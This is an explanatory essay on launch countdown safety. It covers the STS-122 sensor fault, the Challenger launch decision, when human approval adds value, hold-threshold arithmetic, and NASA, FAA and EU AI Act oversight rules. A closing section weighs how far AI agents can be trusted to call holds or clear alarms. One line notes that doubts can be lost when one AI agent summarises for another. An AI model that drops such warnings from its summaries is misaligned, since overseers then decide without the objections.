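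Engineers found the cause in December 2007, after sensors failed again during preparations for mission STS-122. They filled the tank as a test, with time-domain reflectometry equipment connected to the wiring. This equipment sends an electrical pulse down a wire and locates a break from the time the echo takes to return. Sensors 2 and 3 gave erratic readings, sensor 1 got stuck on "wet" less than half an hour after hydrogen covered it, and this time the fault lasted long enough for engineers to locate it.

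The circuits were breaking at a connector where the wires passed through the wall of the hydrogen tank. Engineers soldered its pins and sockets together, tested the new design at launch temperatures, pressures and vibrations, and had no more trouble with it.

The discovery weakens one of the arguments from 2005. The connector was a coupling factor that could affect sensors from both pairs, and in December 2007 it disturbed three of the four in one test. If the same fault had occurred in flight while the tank was running dry, the sensors would probably have failed to detect that, whichever voting rule applied. NASA's decision to fly may still have been reasonable, because the tank was so unlikely to run dry. But the four sensors were much less redundant than the managers had thought, and starting with all four would not have fixed that.

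### Challenger, January 1986

The four-sensor rule dated from the aftermath of the Challenger launch decision, when engineers gave a warning but no automated monitor raised an alarm. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the Shuttle's solid boosters, learned that Challenger would launch the next morning after a night below freezing. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the booster's segments. The engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal a joint quickly at ignition, which could let hot gas burn through.

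They held a telephone conference with NASA and recommended not launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the joint temperature on the coldest previous flight. That flight also had some of the worst leakage past the seals. NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, challenged the recommendation. No launch commit criterion covered the temperature of the joints, and he objected to creating one on the eve of a launch. A criterion did cover air temperature, but the next morning's 36 degrees satisfied it.

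The engineers and NASA looked mainly at flights with damaged seals, and the data looked inconclusive because gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75 degrees. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, led by William Rogers, added the flights without damage. Seals had been damaged on all four flights with joints at 63 degrees or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66 degrees or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300.

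Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion. A senior manager told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The engineers Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch, but the managers decided without them and told NASA that Thiokol now recommended launching. The officials who made the final decision to launch never learned of the original objection. Doubts can be lost in the same way when one AI agent passes a summary to another.

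Challenger broke up 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in the right-hand booster.

No sensor measured whether the seals worked, so the countdown's automatic checks had not failed in the usual sense, and adding redundant computers would have made no difference. The engineers were the only monitors that had detected the hazard, and the managers overrode them.

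NASA had also been overriding a written restriction for months. After an earlier flight came back with a badly eroded seal, the agency made the problem a formal launch constraint, so someone had to resolve or waive it before each flight. Mulloy waived it for every later mission, including Challenger's last. Each safe return made the next waiver easier to justify, although most of those flights were in warmer weather and provided little evidence about a launch in the cold.

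In 2005 the managers delayed the launch for almost two weeks after a failed attempt, and the hazard required both an unlikely shortage of fuel and several broken sensors. In 1986 they had one evening to decide, and a single leaking joint was enough to destroy the Shuttle. The burden of proof also shifted during the 1986 conference. Boisjoly later said that the engineers had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally a contractor had to prove it was safe. They had too little data from cold flights to prove either.

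## Which reviews people should keep

People make some countdown decisions well but would make others too slowly or without enough evidence. The countdown's designers have to choose which decisions need human approval.

### Three views of human approval

One view is that a person should approve every critical launch. The best argument is that monitors and written criteria cover only the hazards somebody thought of. No criterion covered the temperature of Challenger's booster joints in 1986, and only the engineers saw the danger. A person who must approve a launch also has to justify the decision, and so has a reason to ask questions first. US launch licensing rules follow this approach. eCFR's *§ 450.103 System safety program*, part of the online federal regulations, requires a licensed operator to name a mission director who can give final approval to proceed.

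Others think people should handle only the cases that fall outside the written rules. A computer applies a clear rule faster and more consistently than a person, and someone who approves hundreds of routine results may stop checking them. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and researchers, recommends a similar approach for AI agents, in which automated monitors watch an agent as it works and either stop it or pass the problem to a person.

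This approach works only if something detects that a case is unusual. The frozen sensors on XL Airways flight 888T gave ordinary readings, so a computer would have had no obvious trigger for requesting help. The National Academies committee describes a similar weakness in learned novelty detectors. A neural network learns only the features it needs for its training task, so if a new input differs only in other features, the detector may classify it as familiar.

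Skeptics argue that human approval often adds delay and blame rather than safety. A person with a few seconds and the same data as the computer is unlikely to make a better decision, and may block a correct alarm. If the rocket is then lost, its manufacturer can blame whoever pressed the button and leave a faulty design unchanged. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), quotes a warning that too many people see human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once someone is watching it.

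The experiments on automation bias and on pairs of reviewers support part of this argument, but they don't show that people add nothing. The officers who recognized the missile warnings of June 1980 as false are a counterexample.

Each of these views fits some decisions better than others, so they conflict less than they seem to. The case for human approval is strongest when a team has hours to think and can safely stop, and weakest when an engine is about to explode.

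### Five questions about a review

Five questions help to show whether a particular review is worth keeping:

- Is there time to judge? The reviewer has to see the data, understand it and act before the damage happens. The Shuttle's temperature redline could act after 40 milliseconds, which is too fast for anyone.
- Is stopping safe? If it is, a reviewer who is unsure can stop and investigate. If it isn't, a needless stop can itself cause a loss.
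- Does the reviewer have evidence the monitors lack? A separate measurement or a record of a recent repair can help. A second look at the same display usually can't.
- Does the case fall outside what the rule assumed? A limit that engineers chose for warm weather may not work on a freezing morning.
- Who answers for the result? This should be someone who had the time, evidence and authority to make the decision.

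Making someone responsible for a decision doesn't by itself make it more accurate. If a computer has to act within a second, the people who chose and tested its limits should be responsible for the result, because they had time to think. Asking an operator to confirm the action would shift the blame to the operator without adding a real check.

### How likely a hazard must be to justify a hold

Suppose that a needless hold costs 1 unit and a lost vehicle costs 1,000. If a suspected hazard has probability $p$ of being real, launching costs $1{,}000p$ on average. Holding costs $1-p$, because the hold is needless only if the hazard isn't real. Holding is therefore cheaper whenever

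$$p > \frac{1}{1{,}001} \approx 0.1\%$$

With such a low threshold, most holds will be needless. In the earlier example with a single leak monitor, only about 5% of alarms are real. But that is nearly 50 times the threshold, so the team should hold every time the alarm sounds. If the monitor stays silent, the chance of a leak falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000, and the team can go ahead.

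The calculation assumes that every real hazard would destroy the vehicle and that a hold would always prevent this. If a hold prevents a loss in only one out of ten real cases, the threshold rises to about 1%. The calculation also leaves out possible deaths, which would make the loss worse.

Both points apply to the hot battery reading on Artemis II. The battery belonged to the launch abort system, so a fault would have mattered only if the crew had to escape. Suppose that crews need to escape on 1 flight in 100 and that losing a crew counts as a loss of 10,000 units. The threshold is then about 1%. If nine in ten such readings come from bad sensors, the chance of a real fault is still 10%, well above the threshold, so the team needs more evidence before it launches.

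The harm done by a hold also varies. A pause of a few minutes does much less harm than a shutdown after the engines have lit. Long holds tire the people at the consoles. eCFR's *Subpart C—Safety Requirements* requires operators to set maximum shift lengths and minimum rest for safety-critical staff, including rest just before a countdown. Frequent needless holds can also cause the cry-wolf effect.

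The probability $p$ is the hardest number to estimate. Few people can tell a 0.05% chance from a 0.5% chance, although the two fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The National Academies committee wants learned components to give calibrated probabilities, so that events given a 1% chance happen 1% of the time. Checking this near 0.1% would take thousands of comparable cases with known outcomes. Even without a precise $p$, the calculation shows that "probably a false alarm" is a poor reason to launch when the hazard could destroy the rocket.

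### Letting anyone stop the countdown

The low threshold supports a rule that lets any monitor or person stop the countdown but requires wide agreement to go ahead. Artemis II's unanimous go/no-go poll worked this way. In 1986, Thiokol's managers withdrew their engineers' objection without the engineers' agreement. Under such a rule, the objection might have stood until someone answered it with evidence.

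The price is more false holds. Suppose a countdown has 100 automated checks that each raise a false alarm in 0.1% of safe countdowns, and 20 controllers who each call a needless hold in 0.5%. If these errors are independent, the share of safe countdowns that stop is

$$1 - 0.999^{100} \times 0.995^{20} \approx 18\%$$

At the costs above, this comes to 0.18 units per countdown, so the arrangement is worth its cost if it prevents at least one loss in about 5,500 countdowns.

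We can use the same calculation to decide whether to add another reviewer. One more controller adds at most 0.5 percentage points of needless holds, so at least once in 200,000 countdowns they have to prevent a loss that everyone else would miss. In the leak example, a leak goes unreported once in 100,000 countdowns. If every such leak would destroy the rocket, the new controller would have to catch half of them. A controller who misses 60% of them would not be worth adding for leaks alone, though most controllers watch for several hazards.

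An asymmetric rule can also lose its effect over time. Someone blamed for a needless hold may keep quiet on the next launch, and a team tired of holds may widen its limits or issue more waivers. Spare time in the launch window makes both less likely, because the launch can still go ahead after a short hold.

### What NASA, US law and EU law require

NASA (2023) requires a human-rated spacecraft, meaning one fit to carry people, to monitor its rocket during the climb and start an escape automatically if it detects an impending catastrophe, because there is too little time to wait for a person. The crew and ground controllers must each be able to start an escape too, because they will probably have more data than the automatic system.

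The crew must also be able to override the automation, including an automatic abort, unless switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe. They must be able to steer by hand too, except during roughly the first 100,000 feet of the climb, when the rocket has so little structural and thermal margin that following the computer's guidance may be the crew's best option. People also make mistakes, so the system must survive at least one accidental wrong action by an operator, even after another part has failed.

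NASA moved these requirements unchanged from its earlier human-rating rules and plans to revise them to suit its Moon and Mars program and its commercial partners. It still listed both documents in 2026. NASA's head must certify a system before its first crewed flight.

US launch licensing rules mainly protect the public. According to eCFR, an operator must define who may call a hold, a "go" or an abort, and give those people direct access to the real-time safety data they need. A controller who had only an AI agent's summary would arguably not have that access. The operator must also have a safety official who independently monitors compliance and can go straight to the mission director. The director must make sure someone addresses all the official's concerns, which is weaker than a veto. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which issues the licenses, normally gets a console to follow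 the countdown and a line to the mission director.

On 9 November 2026 the FAA proposed three changes to these rules, with comments open until 9 December, according to Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026). One would let an operator switch off the ability to abort during a phase of flight when an abort would do little to reduce the risk of a mass-casualty accident, then switch it back on for a later phase. The proposals are not in force and would not change the mission director's role. Ryan's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* (2026) reports that a broader overhaul of licensing is due in 2027.

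The European Union's AI Act has a more general rule. *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. The article requires people to approve outputs only in remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exemptions for areas such as policing and border control.

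Knowing about automation bias may not help much by itself, since Skitka's training on it did not reduce how many unannounced events students missed. A stop button protects people only if the machine has a safe state, which a rocket in flight often lacks.

Article 14 does not apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU set these later dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late, and by October only one had appeared. Annex III's list of critical infrastructure, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes electricity, gas and water supply but does not name space launch. Article 14 would therefore cover an AI safety monitor for a power grid, but perhaps not one for a launch pad.

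### Applying the questions to seven decisions

The table gives the time available for each decision, whether stopping is safe, and who should therefore decide.

| Decision | Time to judge | Is stopping safe? | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final "go" | Minutes | Yes | A named person, after a poll |
| Hold | Seconds to hours | Usually, on the pad | Any monitor or person, without approval |
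| Waiver | Hours or days, if the team takes them | Yes | A named person who did not ask for it |
| Declaring a sensor faulty | Minutes or more on the ground, often less than a second in flight | Yes on the ground, often not in flight | People on the ground, a tested rule in flight |
| Changing a limit | Usually weeks | Yes | People, after tests |
| Engine shutdown in flight | A fraction of a second | Depends on the phase of flight | A computer, which people can inhibit |
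| Flight termination | Seconds | No, it destroys the rocket | A computer or safety officer, using limits set before launch |

People should keep the final "go" because they may know about a problem that no criterion covers. But if each controller in the poll only confirms that every light is green, the poll repeats what the computers have already checked. It would add more if controllers also had to report anything odd that is still within limits, such as a steadily rising pressure.

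A hold should take effect immediately, because requiring someone to approve it adds another chance of a miss. Once the team understands the fault, a person should decide whether to restart the countdown.

A waiver needs human judgment because the people who write a rule can't foresee every exception to it. It also needs a senior approver if the possible loss is severe. NASA (2021) lets lower levels of its safety organization approve many departures from agency safety requirements, but not those for human-rated spaceflight or nuclear flight safety. That policy covers whole programs, but the same reasoning applies to single countdowns. To prevent a run of waivers like the one that preceded Challenger's loss, each waiver could expire after one flight and list the conditions that would cancel it, such as colder weather.

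Some criteria should never be waived on launch day. The eCFR rules require licensed operators to verify before flight that they have met every criterion needed for public safety, and do not let the launch team waive any of them on its own authority.

Declaring a sensor faulty cancels its alarm, so it should require as much evidence as a waiver does. On the ground, engineers can look for a test that would distinguish a real hazard from a faulty sensor. In flight, a computer can safely discard many readings that are physically impossible. A rule that discards whichever sensor differs from the others is riskier, because it can reject the only correct one, as happened on the A321 from Bilbao.

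People should control the limits too, because one wrong number affects every redundant computer that uses it. There is usually time for a second engineer to check a new value and test it on data from past flights. A change during the countdown deserves more suspicion, because the team then knows which value would allow the launch.

People can't judge a shutdown during an engine failure, but they can decide in advance whether to allow one, as Jenny Howard did on flight 51-F. She considered whether Challenger could survive losing another engine, a factor the temperature rule did not include.

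US rules for flight termination put nearly all the judgment before launch. The system must end the flight if valid data show that the rocket has crossed a safety limit, or if the tracking data are invalid and the rocket might cross a limit if it keeps flying. Engineers must design the limits to avoid terminations that would put the public at more risk than continued flight. If astronauts are aboard, NASA requires the destruct command to start their escape first and leave them enough time to get away.

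Where a failure could cause the most casualties, the parts of this system on the rocket and any on the ground must each have a design reliability of 0.999 with 95% confidence. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3,000 failure-free activations of each part, so operators also rely on design and analysis.

### Where an AI agent's advice may enter

An AI agent can safely help in ways that leave every alarm in place, such as searching maintenance records, suggesting causes for an odd reading, and proposing a test that would tell a broken sensor from a real hazard. Controllers should still record their own judgment before they see the agent's conclusion.

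An agent could also have the power to call a hold. One that needlessly held 2% of safe countdowns would be worth having if it prevented a loss that would otherwise have been missed at least once in 50,000 countdowns. An agent with a worse record could instead send its warnings to a controller, who would have to answer them before the final "go".

Clearing another monitor's alarm is much riskier. When the single leak monitor raises an alarm, the chance of a leak is about 5%, and the agent needs enough evidence to bring that below 0.1% before clearing it. Even if the agent correctly clears every false alarm, it can wrongly clear at most about 2% of real ones. An alarm from the two-out-of-three vote is real 46% of the time, so the limit falls to about 0.12%. By the 3/n rule, showing that the agent meets these limits would take about 150 and 2,500 consecutive real or realistic leaks, respectively,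 with no wrong clearances.

Published results are far from this standard. In the oil-well test by Lopes and colleagues, a language model rejected about a third of correct fault diagnoses. Newer models may do much better, but someone would have to measure them on the alarms in question. The National Academies committee concluded in 2025 that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards. Until an agent has passed such a test on evidence separate from the suspect sensor, it should therefore not clear an alarm about a hazard that could destroy the rocket.

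Simple programs already clear some alarms by fixed, predictable rules, as the Shuttle's engine computer did when it disqualified sensors. An agent could propose a test, such as opening a vent valve to see whether the pressure falls, and leave such a program or a person to evaluate the result.

The standard can be lower for minor alarms. Partnership on AI recommends matching the controls to the stakes, to how easily someone can undo the action, and to the agent's abilities, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions. By those criteria, an agent might be allowed to close a duplicate alert that a controller can reopen. Sorting alarms by importance can do more harm, because if an agent puts a real leak at the bottom of a long list, the controller may never reach it.
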